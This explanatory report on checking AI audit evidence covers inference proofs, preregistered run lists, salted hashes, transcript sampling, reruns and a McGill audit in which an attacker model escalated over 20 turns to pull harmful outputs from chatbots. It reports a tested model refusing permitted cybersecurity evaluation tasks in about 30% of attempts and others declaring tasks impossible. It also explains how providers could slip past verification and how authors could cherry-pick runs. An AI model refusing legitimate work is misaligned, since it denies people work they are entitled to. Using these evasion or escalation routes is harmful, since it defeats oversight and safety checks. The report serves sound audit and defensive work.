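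On one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, FlashProve handled about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 MB, and checking it took 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Per graphics processor, proving took about 72 times as long as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figure reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

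If each of the ten conversations in the 7-of-10 report fit into 1,024 tokens, the proofs would total about 188 MB, and a reader could check them in about three minutes. But 1,024 tokens is only about 750 English words, including the prompt, so a conversation that turns bad after thirty exchanges would not fit.

Solberg notes that FlashProve's default setting checks only one token, the one the model ranks highest after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but it applies a looser standard than requiring each to be the model's top choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as valid. That is a serious gap for a safety audit, because the missing end could contain a warning or a crisis line's number.

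Ordinary replies don't match the whole-number version well either. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from conventional inference matched that version's top choice at every position. This is a compatibility problem and doesn't suggest that anyone swapped the model, but it means a provider can't simply prove past chats exactly.

Each checked token depends on all the text before it, including any system prompt that influenced the reply, so a company that keeps its system prompt secret would apparently have to reveal it to the checker. The checker also needs to get the model's commitment from someone they trust, as Ticong points out, because an unconfirmed commitment from the provider could be to any model.

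Anthropic acknowledges the prototype's limits. Help Net Security reports that its researchers wrote formal proofs of the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. The fast checking program has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with the Lean version on every test. Infobae adds that FlashProve supports only mixture-of-experts models, does not hide a model's architecture, and might leak information about the weights through the time it takes to produce a proof. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says neither Anthropic nor other laboratories plan to use it.

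### Whole replies and hidden prompts

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves that the model produced the whole reply, including the point where it stops and any random sampling. It handles up to 16,384 tokens. For a 4,096-token sequence with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. It also covers the whole prompt, so an undisclosed system prompt would make the check fail.

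Sable does not hide the weights completely. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so it is meant for models whose weights are already public. Independent authors could run such a model on a rented machine and prove their own transcripts without asking anyone. The proof would apply to Sable's whole-number version of the model, whose top choice agrees with the usual version's at 86.3% of positions. The random seed, the number that determines the sampling, must come from a source the author can't control. Otherwise the author could try thousands of seeds and keep the most alarming reply, and the proof would still be valid.

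Song's FlashProve-Next covers more hidden material. The provider commits in advance to its system prompts and sampling rule as well as the weights. The proof covers these and the model's hidden reasoning without revealing them. The provider can keep using floating-point arithmetic. To save work, the system checks only a random sample of the computation.

This sampling makes the guarantee too loose for many safety audits. At the default thresholds, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these thresholds to catch a provider that saves money on a large scale, but changing a single sentence can determine whether a transcript shows encouragement of self-harm. Stricter thresholds are possible but cost more. Song's work is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its full proofs so far use much smaller models than FlashProve's.

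### Random audits

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) designed *IMMACULATE* so that a provider doesn't have to prove every reply. A trusted auditor sends queries that look like those of ordinary users, and asks the provider for proofs only after the replies arrive. The provider can't tell in advance which replies it will have to prove, so it has to treat all requests honestly.

The provider first commits to the full-precision model. For each reply, it also commits to the scores that the running model gave to the possible next tokens. In an audit, it proves how far these scores are from those of the full-precision model. The method works with ordinary floating-point inference because rounding changes the scores slightly and predictably, while using another model changes them much more.

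Guo and colleagues give an example of how many audits are necessary. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and an audit recognises only 1% of the bad replies it sees, each audited query has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of exposing the provider. The number of queries needed for a 95% chance of catching it is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

The 1% recognition rate is an assumption for this example. Guo and colleagues report that, in experiments on several kinds of model, the method reliably separated honest from dishonest providers and reduced throughput by less than 1%.

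Such audits are good evidence about a provider's general conduct, but they do little to verify a particular transcript unless the auditor picked it. Their guarantee also applies only to providers that misbehave on at least 10% of queries. At 1%, the same calculation gives about 30,000 queries. The method is designed to detect substituted models, reduced precision and inflated token counts, not hidden instructions.

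Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, describe another way to limit the extra computation. The provider commits to the model's intermediate results, and the checker asks the provider to open selected parts. With LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the provider's computing time, while the check took 0.12% of the inference time and needed no graphics processor. The scheme covers the client's input, but it assumes that a trusted party has published the model. Baser and colleagues write that the commitment checks alone "do not establish provenance". *TOPLOC* uses fingerprints of intermediate results, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, which detected every changed model, prompt or precision in its tests. The checker needs the weights here too.

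### An identity hash for each snapshot

Because the model behind a product name can change without notice, some proposals would have developers publish an identity hash for every snapshot they deploy. Reproducible builds already allow a similar check for software, since anyone can compile the published source code and compare the result's hash with the official one.

The hash needs to cover the system prompt, number format and sampling rule as well as the weights, because the same weights behave differently when any of these changes. Song's version covers them all for this reason. An author could then quote the hash with each transcript, and the developer could no longer vaguely claim that the test must have used an older version.

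The hash alone doesn't prove which model produced a transcript, because outsiders can't recompute it from secret weights and a provider could leave it unchanged while serving a different model. It becomes useful evidence if the provider also supplies proofs of inference, or if an independent body keeps a copy of the model and releases it later, so that anyone can check the hash and replay old transcripts. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, and describes this as feasible with current methods. Such proof would also let users check whether a third party's evaluation still applies to the model they are using.

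### Comparing two interfaces statistically

Without help from the provider, an outsider can also test whether two interfaces appear to serve the same model. They send the same short prompts to both many times and compare the answers. Suppose one interface answers "Name an animal" with "fox" in 40 of 100 tries, and the other does so in 22 of 100. If both had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 6 times in 1,000. A real test uses many prompts and adjusts for the number of comparisons.

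The test is much weaker if the provider substitutes the model only occasionally. If the second interface sends one request in ten to the other model, its rate of "fox" answers falls from 40% to 38.2%, and the tester needs about 11,500 answers from each interface for an 80% chance of detecting the substitution. Guo and colleagues add that such methods generally lack formal guarantees and that a provider can adapt to evade them.

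A difference between two sets of replies does not prove that the weights differ, because a system prompt or sampling setting can also change the replies, especially when comparing an app with an API. If the named model's snapshot is still available, statistical tests are most useful for checking whether an audit's whole collection of replies looks like that model's output. They can't authenticate a single quotation. A forger could also get the real model to write the damaging replies under secret instructions, and the style would then match.

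### Who has to cooperate

| Evidence | Who must help the author | Prompt and hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or export | Nobody | What the author shows, usually without the app's own instructions |
| Share link | The provider, by hosting the page | The shared turns, but often not instructions or memory |
| Request identifier | The provider's staff | Whatever the logs contain |
| Web-session proof | An independent notary | Everything the tester sent and revealed, but nothing the provider added |
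| Signed reply | The provider | Whatever the provider includes in the signature |
| FlashProve | The provider, for a closed model | All text before the checked token, up to the 1,024-token limit |
| Sable | Nobody, for an open-weight model | The whole prompt |
| FlashProve-Next | The provider | The prompt and the hidden instructions, which stay secret |
| IMMACULATE | The provider and a trusted auditor | The auditor's prompt, but not hidden instructions |
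| TensorCommitments | The provider and a trusted party for the set-up | The client's input |
| Statistical test | Nobody | Neither, for a past transcript |

Without the provider's help, an author can today get the strongest evidence by testing a fixed snapshot through an API and having an independent notary attest to the web sessions. The author should also reveal the complete requests, including the system prompt, and publish the request identifiers. For tests in a consumer app, share links are the practical choice, supported by an export that a reviewer downloads. If the model's weights are public, the author can name the exact weights and settings and use a tool such as Sable to prove that the replies came from them.

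The 7-of-10 report could add only some of this evidence now. If the conversations took place in an app, it may still be possible to create share links. If they went through an API and the identifiers were saved, the provider may still have the logs. But a notary would have had to take part while the conversations were happening.

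## What can be checked when runs are missing or transcripts are redacted?

If an independent notary had attested every session in the 7-of-10 report, readers would know that the ten conversations were genuine, but not whether the author had left out forty others. A hash or signature covers only the material the author chose to include, so missing runs are harder to detect than altered ones.

### How a true report can mislead

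Take a behaviour that a model shows in 1% of runs. An author who does 200 runs will see it at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

If the author publishes that one transcript and doesn't mention the other 199, the report can be entirely true and most readers will still think the behaviour is far more common than it is. How much the omission matters depends on what the report claims. One genuine transcript is enough to show that a model can do something, and for a very dangerous behaviour, that may be all a developer needs to know. But one transcript is almost no evidence of how often the behaviour occurs.

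Choosing which scenarios to report has a similar effect. If the true rate is 30% in every scenario, the chance that at least seven of ten runs of a given scenario show the behaviour is about 1%. But the chance of getting at least one such result is about 19% for an author who tries 20 scenarios, and about 66% for one who tries 100. Reporting only the worst scenario would then present a chance result as a finding.

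An author can also inflate a rate by choosing when to stop. If the true rate is 10%, and the author stops at the first alarming reply and reports "1 in N runs", the reported rate will average about 26%. (For a true rate p, the average is −p ln p / (1 − p).) The author has left out no runs, so readers need to know the stopping rule to see why the rate is too high.

Timestamps don't stop an author from hiding runs. An author who does fifty runs can timestamp each transcript separately and reveal only ten, all with valid proofs. The other forty hashes look like any others in the public record, so nobody else would know that they belong to the same audit. Predictions are just as easy to fake. If ten scenarios can each end well or badly, there are 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes. An author can timestamp a separate list of predictions for each combination, for free, and later reveal only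 the list that turned out to be right.

### A plan, a run list and one commitment

The remedies have to be in place before the results are known:

1. Before the first run, the author publishes and timestamps a plan. It names the model snapshot, the scenarios, the scoring rule and the grounds for excluding a run.
2. The plan contains a numbered run list, for example 1 to 100, with the scenario for each number.
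3. It also gives a stopping rule, such as "stop after run 100" or "stop when the budget runs out".
4. After the last run, the author makes a list with each run number next to the salted hash of its transcript, and timestamps the list as a whole.
5. The report gives an outcome for every number, including runs that crashed or that the author excluded.

Anyone can see whether a number is missing from a published list of numbered transcript hashes. Publishing the whole list is better than publishing only the root of a Merkle tree, which doesn't show how many transcripts are under it. A hundred hashes take up 6,400 characters, so they fit in an appendix.

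An author can still get round this by trying scenarios in private and then registering a plan for the ones that worked. The rate would be fair for those scenarios, but they would have been selected for their results, so a good plan describes any earlier trials. An author could also go through the entire list several times and publish the most alarming set, though this takes many more runs when the plan is larger. If the true rate is 30%, getting a positive result in at least 7 of 10 runs takes about 94 attempts on average, or 940 runs. With 100 runs per attempt, even reaching 40% takes about 50 attempts, or 5,000 runs.

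Providers bill for API use, so their records also contain an independent count of requests. An author could open an account just for the audit and let a reviewer compare its usage page with the run list. This costs nothing and would catch many cases where runs were left out without disclosure, though not those where someone used a second account.

### A frozen protocol in use

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) provides an example from a related kind of audit. Developers often compress a model, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, and then claim that it performs as well as the original. Singh examined 16 such claims to see whether the developers had tested enough questions to support them. Singh also compared original and compressed models on about 1,700 model-task combinations, using question-by-question results published by others.

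Singh fixed the audit protocol on 15 July 2026, before calculating whether any of the claims had enough evidence, and froze the list of claims separately. Readers can use the frozen list's SHA-256 hash to check that the released list is unchanged. Singh recorded later changes to the protocol in dated amendments and noted in each whether the change came after seeing results. Singh also disclosed collecting five of the claims before writing the protocol and knowing the results of two trial comparisons, which the headline figures leave out.

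These records let readers trace a mistake in the headline. The protocol set a margin of 2 percentage points for calling two models equivalent, or the claim's own margin "when it states one". On the first pass, 1 of 12 assessable claims rested on too few questions. Singh then reread the rule and treated each source's largest reported difference as its stated margin, which raised the count to 5. A separate ruling lowered it to 4, and that figure was public for ten days. But none of the sources had stated a margin, so an amendment of 31 July restored the 2-point margin, and the count is now 1 of 11. If Singh had not frozen the wording, outsiders could hardly have told whether this was a correction or a change of mind.

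The other mistake concerned missing data. Singh wrote new code from the protocol's text and used it to recalculate ten comparisons from the raw files. All 262 figures matched, but the exercise revealed that the original program had silently dropped hundreds of comparisons. The omissions were not random, because some were pairs in which someone had tested the compressed model again later. Fixing the program raised the number of analysed comparisons from 1,254 to 1,807. Checking more of the published figures would not have exposed the fault, because they were correct for the incomplete set of comparisons that the program had kept.

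Singh dates each freeze by its entry in a version-control system. These dates normally come from the author's own computer, so a cryptographic timestamp on each frozen file would be stronger evidence of the order of events.

### Matching attempts to outcomes

CAP-SRP (short for Content/Creative AI Profile – Safe Refusal Provenance) is a logging scheme meant for AI providers, but its counting rule would suit auditors too. VeritasChain, a standards organisation, released it in January 2026 so that providers could show that their systems had refused harmful requests. As VeritasChain's *CAP-SRP v0.1.0 Released* (2026) explains, the system logs an attempt before it evaluates a request, and afterwards logs one outcome: a generation, a refusal or an error. The totals must therefore satisfy

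attempts = generations + refusals + errors

If a log contains 1,000 attempts, 700 generations, 280 refusals and 15 errors, five attempts have no recorded outcome. Either the system is still working on them or something has gone wrong with the log. A provider that logs each attempt before knowing its outcome can't choose which attempts to record based on how they turn out.

In the October version of the draft specification *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, Kamimura (2026) acknowledges two gaps in the rule. First, the equation still balances if someone deletes an attempt together with its outcome. Detecting this requires a commitment to the whole set, including the number of entries. Second, a request that the system never logged can't be counted. VeritasChain conceded in January that CAP-SRP does not claim to prove that no generation went unlogged. Kamimura adds that secure hardware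 alone would not establish that a system logged every request.

Kamimura knows of no outside implementation, and no regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted one of these records in a proceeding. The counting rule is still useful, and for an audit it becomes: planned runs = runs that show the behaviour + runs that don't + runs that failed or were excluded. If the plan for the 7-of-10 report had listed fifty runs, readers would expect to find all fifty in those three groups. As with CAP-SRP, the count would miss any run that was never listed.

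### Hiding one message and showing the rest

An author with a good reason to hide part of a transcript can still commit to all of it, by hashing every message separately with its own salt. For a transcript of four messages, the author makes an index:

```
1   system prompt   H(salt1, text1)
2   user            H(salt2, text2)
3   model           H(salt3, text3)
4   user            H(salt4, text4)
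```

The author then hashes the index itself and timestamps the result. If the user's last message contains a home address, the author publishes the index together with the first three texts and their salts, and keeps text4 and salt4 back. A reader does the following:

1. Hash each of the three texts with its salt, and compare the results with lines 1 to 3 of the index.
2. Hash the whole index, and compare the result with the timestamped value.

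If everything matches, nobody has changed the three visible messages since the timestamp. The reader also knows that one message is missing and where it belongs. The author can later show the missing message to a trusted reader, who can check it against the same index.

Each hash needs its own salt, because publishing a shared one would let anyone test guesses about the hidden messages. The author can also hash each sentence of a message separately, to hide a single dangerous instruction and still publish the rest. If the index included word counts, readers could see whether they are missing a line or a page.

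The index can't reveal a message that the author deleted before creating the index. It also can't show that the labels are accurate, so a hidden message labeled "user" might be a second system prompt.

All the hashes still match if the author hides the system prompt instead of the address, but the reader loses much more information. If the visible reply is cruel to a distressed user, the reader can't tell from the hashes whether the model failed badly or merely followed an instruction to play a cruel character.

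In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. They write that to decide whether an agent cheated, an evaluator needs all the instructions the agent received. Even evaluators may have trouble reconstructing these instructions, because they can come from the test, the software around the model and the model's provider.

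A description of the hidden text helps a little. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, keeps the system prompt of one of its studies private because it sees a small risk to future tests. It discloses that the prompt is 144 words long and instructs the agent to work without user input and to be rigorous, creative and tenacious. Outsiders have to take this description on trust, as they do with many redactions in developers' own reports. If the institute also published a salted hash of the prompt, anyone later given the prompt could at least confirm that it was the same text.

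### Letting chance choose what an outsider reads

A large audit may have too many transcripts for an outsider to read them all, and the author may not want to hand them all over. The author can instead let a trusted person read a random sample:

1. The author publishes and timestamps a numbered list with the salted hash and the scorer's verdict for each transcript.
2. The author also names a future source of public randomness, such as the first Bitcoin block after noon the next day.
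3. Once that block exists, anyone can use its hash to work out which k transcripts the reader will see.
4. The reader receives those transcripts in full, including system prompts, checks them against the list and judges them by the published scoring rule.

If the scorer got 10% of the transcripts wrong, 30 random ones include at least one of these errors with a probability of

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

If a scorer got 10% of transcripts wrong, 30 transcripts drawn at random from a large set have about a 96% chance of including at least one error. In a set of only 100, the chance is about 98%, because each correctly scored transcript the reader draws raises the share of errors among the rest. A reader who finds no errors in 30 can therefore be reasonably confident that the scorer got fewer than about 10% wrong. The sample is much less likely to catch rarer errors. If the scorer got 1% of a large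 set wrong, the chance of including an error falls to 26%.

Readers also miss some errors, so they need larger samples. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in calculating how many transcripts to read before ruling out a given fault in a benchmark. People who notice 80% of faults need to read about 75 transcripts without finding any to rule out a fault rate of 5%. With an automated scanner that detects only half, the number of transcripts rises to about 120. By the same reasoning, a reader who catches 80% of scoring errors has a 92% chance of finding one in the sample of 30 above, and needs 36 transcripts to bring that chance back to 95%.

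If the behaviour is rare, it makes sense to sample flagged and unflagged transcripts separately. Suppose the scorer marked 14 of 200 transcripts as showing encouragement of self-harm. A random 30 would include only about two of them, too few to test the headline finding well. The reader could instead check all 14 and a random 30 of the other 186. Kirgis and colleagues likewise recommend that people check a balanced selection from each category when a model does the scoring.

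The random number used to pick the sample has to come from a source the author doesn't control, after the author has committed to the list of transcripts. Picking the sample with the list's own hash is simpler but lets the author keep changing a salt until the hash picks a favorable sample. If 10 out of 100 transcripts are mis-scored, a random sample of 30 misses all of them about once in 44 tries, and a computer can make that many tries in an instant. The author must also not be able to withdraw a transcript after the draw, so any sampled transcript the reader doesn't get to see should count as a failure.

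Reading thirty ordinary chat transcripts of 1,000 words each takes only about two hours. But many of the agent transcripts that the UK AI Security Institute studied contain more than 10,000 words, and reading thirty of that length would take at least twenty hours.

Sampling is a good way to test whether transcripts were scored correctly and whether excerpts represent their context fairly. It doesn't reveal runs that the author left off the list, and it won't expose careful forgeries. A made-up conversation can be coherent, match its hash and be scored correctly, so a reader could go through thirty of them without noticing. To check that the sampled conversations took place, the reader could ask the provider to look up their request identifiers.

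### What transcripts reveal that scores hide

*Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute reviewed its own tests and saw how much a score can conceal. The institute had given nine models from two developers 71 cybersecurity tasks each. In every task, the model had to find a hidden string of text, called a flag, using tools such as a command line and Python. Each model attempted each task ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The headline score was the proportion of tasks that a model solved at least once. The newest model from each developer solved 55%, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

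Staff first read some of the failed attempts at ten tasks. They then counted messages and tool calls across all the transcripts, searched for key phrases, and used another model to look for certain kinds of statement in a smaller set. One model, B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. These transcripts ran to about 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted this through the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

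Three other models started some tasks and then declared them impossible, asked the user for help or stopped using their tools. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the institute had set it to "high".

The scoring program had counted all of this as failure. The institute concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused, and that B4 might have scored much higher. It did not repeat the tests with the faults fixed, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also acknowledged that it had no strict procedure for choosing which transcripts to read, and that it only spot-checked the model that did the searching.

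The same kind of mistake could make a model look safer than it is in a behavioural audit. If a scorer counts an empty reply or an error message as a refusal, the reported rate of bad behaviour will be too low.

Some of these faults can be detected without reading the transcripts. Staff had already noticed B4's refusals while reading, but message counts helped show how common they were, because about 30% of B4's transcripts had nearly the same length. An author who can't release transcripts could still publish the number of messages, the length of each reply and the number of tool calls for every run. The institute published charts of these figures while withholding the transcripts, the real task prompts and the names of the models.

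Kirgis and colleagues measured how much faulty tasks can change a score, using the airline version of τ-Bench, a test in which agents provide customer service to a simulated customer. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. The official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and there were database or grading errors in eight. They scored each agent by the proportion of tasks it got right five times out of five. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average score for 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

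These figures imply an average of only 1.6% on the tasks they removed, which is consistent with many of those tasks being close to impossible. But Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed. They would have been less likely to notice faults that let agents pass undeservedly, so 40% may be a little too high.

Transcripts can also reveal differences between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on the test, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy roughly four times as often. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent supplied with the benchmark had real test examples in its instructions, which could have inflated scores. The researchers discovered this from the logs only after they had finished evaluating the agent.

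Automated reading makes such checks affordable. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £30 to search 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement. Mohl and colleagues used scanners to find confirmed faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a person reading a random sample would probably have missed. The scanners missed some faults, and their performance varied widely between benchmarks. They are best used on the full set, while a person reads the random sample.

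### Four levels of access

| Arrangement | Who can read the transcripts | What outsiders can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone | Integrity, scoring and the context of every quotation | Exposes private details, dangerous instructions and test prompts |
| Vetted readers | A few people, under an agreement | The same, but only those readers can do it | Everyone else relies on the readers' competence and independence |
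| Escrow | Nobody until an agreed date or event | Until then, only that a matching file is in safe keeping | Delays every check of the contents |
| Excerpts only | Nobody beyond the author | The wording of the excerpts, and their integrity if the author hashed each message | The author chooses what readers see |

Full release is best when a transcript contains nothing dangerous or private, because critics can then look for faults the author never thought of. For other transcripts, Kirgis and colleagues recommend combining anonymisation with access for independent evaluators. A friend's statement that the transcripts "look fine" is very weak evidence, so the agreement with the evaluators should let them publish how many transcripts they saw, who selected the transcripts and how often they disagreed with the scorer.

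In escrow, the author deposits the file with an independent party, such as a university library or a law firm, with instructions on when to release it. That party should recompute the hash on receipt, because the author could otherwise deposit the wrong file or an empty one. Once the file is deposited, the author can't lose it or refuse to show it. Escrow suits material that is sensitive only for a time, such as a prompt that gets past a safeguard the developer is about to fix. Instructions for making a weapon will be just as dangerous in a year, so they call for vetted readers instead.

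For a report as small as the 7-of-10 one, a vetted reader could read all ten transcripts, with their system prompts, in an afternoon and report whether the seven really show encouragement of self-harm. If the author also shared the account's usage record, the reader could check whether there had been ten conversations or fifty.

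## Can another researcher rerun the scenarios and get the same result?

The main finding of the 7-of-10 report is about how a model behaves, so if that model is still available, another researcher can test the finding without seeing the original transcripts. They can run the same scenarios, keep their own records and count how often the model encourages self-harm. If it does so in 36 of 50 new conversations, readers have good reason to believe the finding, whatever they think of the original author's record-keeping.

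A rerun can't show that the original conversations took place. If the author made up all ten but guessed correctly how the model behaves, a second researcher would find the same rate even though every quotation was fake. A different result wouldn't prove fabrication either, since the model may have changed in the meantime. The second researcher's transcripts could also be invented or incomplete, but readers would no longer depend on one person's word.

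### What the author has to release

| Item | What the second researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The exact text of every user message, in order. If a model wrote the messages, its name, settings and instructions |
| System prompt | The full text, or a statement that there was none |
| Model | The snapshot, the dates, and the route to it (the developer's API, a reseller or an app) |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, any other limits on word choice, maximum reply length, and the seed if there was one |
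| Tools | Their definitions and what they returned |
| Account state | Stored memory, custom instructions, stated age, region, and free or paid plan |
| Runs | How many the author planned, finished and excluded, and why |
| Scoring | The rubric, the threshold and the scorer. For a model, also its snapshot, prompt and settings |

Rerunning the scenarios doesn't require the author to publish the model's replies, which are often the dangerous part. If the prompts themselves are dangerous, a vetted researcher can do the rerun.

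Even with a complete list, an outsider may not be able to reproduce the result if the author had special access. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters on its API for the other. Anthropic also used a non-public "helpful-only" variant of Claude Opus 4 to play the user. An outsider with an ordinary account would face filters that the original testers did not, and would have to use a different model to play the user.

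Another researcher who has one full transcript can also test a single reply by sending everything before it to the model through the API and requesting the next reply a hundred times. This measures how often the model gives such an answer at that point, but the earlier replies in the transcript might still be forged.

### Why identical inputs give different replies

Most of the variation is deliberate. A model gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature determines how strictly it favours the highest. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula for the probability of token i, with score z_i, at temperature T:

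P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a reply could start with "Sorry" or "Sure", with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Sorry" approaches 100%, and by convention a temperature of exactly zero means the model always takes the top-scoring token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that, in practice, replies still vary at temperature zero. The cause is the same rounding that complicates verifiable inference. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server handles several users' requests in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the batch's size can change how the server adds the numbers. A fixed seed doesn't help,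 because it controls only the random choice of tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). The replies first diverged at around the 103rd token. When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. Users of a commercial API can't install that software on the provider's machines.

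Rounding matters most when token probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several kinds of graphics processor and found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that is almost certain to refuse should therefore refuse on any machine, while in a borderline case it could refuse on one machine and comply on another. The overall effect can be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on the same tasks varied by double-digit percentages between temperature-zero runs.

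A second researcher shouldn't expect to reproduce the quoted sentences, and failing to do so is not evidence against the author. It is more useful to compare how often the reported behavior occurs in the original runs and in the rerun.

### Models that change or disappear

Asking for a dated snapshot reduces the risk that the model changes without notice, but developers withdraw old snapshots, and after that nobody outside the company can rerun the audit on the original model. An open-weight model stays available to anyone who has saved a copy. For closed models, it makes sense to arrange a rerun before publication or within weeks of it.

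Some APIs return the probabilities of the tokens they choose. An author could save these for a few fixed prompts on the day of the audit, so that a second researcher can later check whether they have changed. A large, lasting change would suggest a different model or set-up, but small changes mean little. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows GPT-4.1's probabilities fluctuating over two weeks in response to the single letter "x".

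### Comparing 7 of 10 with 3 of 50

Suppose a second researcher does 50 runs of the invented report's scenarios and finds encouragement of self-harm in 3, or 6%. To compare this with the original 70%, they need a range for each rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. For a share p of n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

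For 7 of 10, this gives (0.892 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 40% to 89%. The exact interval given earlier, 35% to 93%, is wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage, while the Wilson interval's coverage is only close to 95% on average. For 3 of 50, the Wilson interval is about 2% to 16%.

The two intervals are far apart, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. If the underlying rate were the same for both researchers, and 10 of the 60 runs showed the behaviour, at least seven of those ten would fall in the first researcher's small sample only about 3 times in 100,000.

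A smaller rerun would have been much less conclusive. With 3 of 10, the interval would be about 11% to 60%, which overlaps the original's. A gap that large in either direction would occur by chance about 18% of the time. A hundred runs are enough to measure any rate to within about ten percentage points. These figures assume independent runs, so they are too optimistic if, for example, an app remembers earlier conversations.

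### Finding out why the results differ

Each of the likely explanations for the gap predicts a different result in a further test.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The scorers used different standards | The author's scorer judges the 50 new transcripts | It marks about 35 of them, not 3 |
| The author's set-up had hidden context | The second researcher sends the author's complete saved requests, including system prompt and memory | The rate rises to about 70% |
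| The model changed | The same scenarios on the old snapshot and the new one | About 70% on the old, about 6% on the new |
| The author selected the runs | The author repeats the audit with a published run list and the old snapshot | The rate falls well below 70% |

The scoring test should come first, because it needs no new runs and the author's transcripts can stay private. If the author's scorer also marks only about 3 of the 50, scoring is probably not the cause. To test for hidden context, the second researcher can then remove the system prompt, the memory and the other additions one at a time to see which affects the result.

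Selection could easily produce a gap of this size. If the author had actually held 50 conversations and 7 had gone badly, the fair comparison would be 7 of 50 with 3 of 50. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 32% of the time, so the two results would agree quite well.

Rerunning the scenarios could do little to distinguish invented transcripts from selected ones, because the second researcher would see a low rate of the reported behavior in either case, whatever they tried. Distinguishing them would require evidence of origin, such as the provider's logs. If the old model snapshot is no longer available, researchers may never be able to settle the question.

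### The McGill audit

Steel, Owen and Bridgman tested four chatbots in May and June 2026 for *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), a technical brief published by their research centres at McGill University. They chose ten harmful outputs, such as bullying messages aimed at a particular child, from six categories in a Canadian online-safety bill. An open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, played a determined user who starts with a harmless topic and works towards the harmful request over at most 20 turns. A larger open-weight model scored each reply.

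For ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, they tested both the API and the app. Meta AI had no public API, which left seven systems. Ten outputs in two languages with three runs each make 60 runs per system, or 420 in all, and 145 of them succeeded. The brief gives success rates by system and language, from which a reader can work out the counts:

| Product | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |
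| Gemini | 37 of 60 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Claude | 1 of 60 (2%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Meta AI | Not tested | 3 of 60 (5%) |

The individual counts add up to 145, which is consistent with the headline total, but some comparisons based on them are weaker than others. A policy memo by Steel and colleagues describes a "fortyfold gap between products", which matches Gemini's 40 successes in the app against Claude's single success through the API. Among the apps, which are what the public uses, the largest gap is 40 to 3, or about thirteenfold. The fortyfold ratio also rests on a single Claude success, so one more would halve it.

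ChatGPT's app looked clearly safer than its API, but the two were not running the same model. Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API. The app gave their free account the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the flagship GPT-5.5 the other 7%, sometimes switching from the flagship partway through a conversation. They concluded that they could not tell whether the app's protections or the different model explained the gap. If GPT-5.3-mini is available through the API, running the same attacks on it there would help separate the two explanations. A rate near the app's 38% would suggest that the model explains the gap, and a rate near the API's 62% would suggest that the app's protections do.

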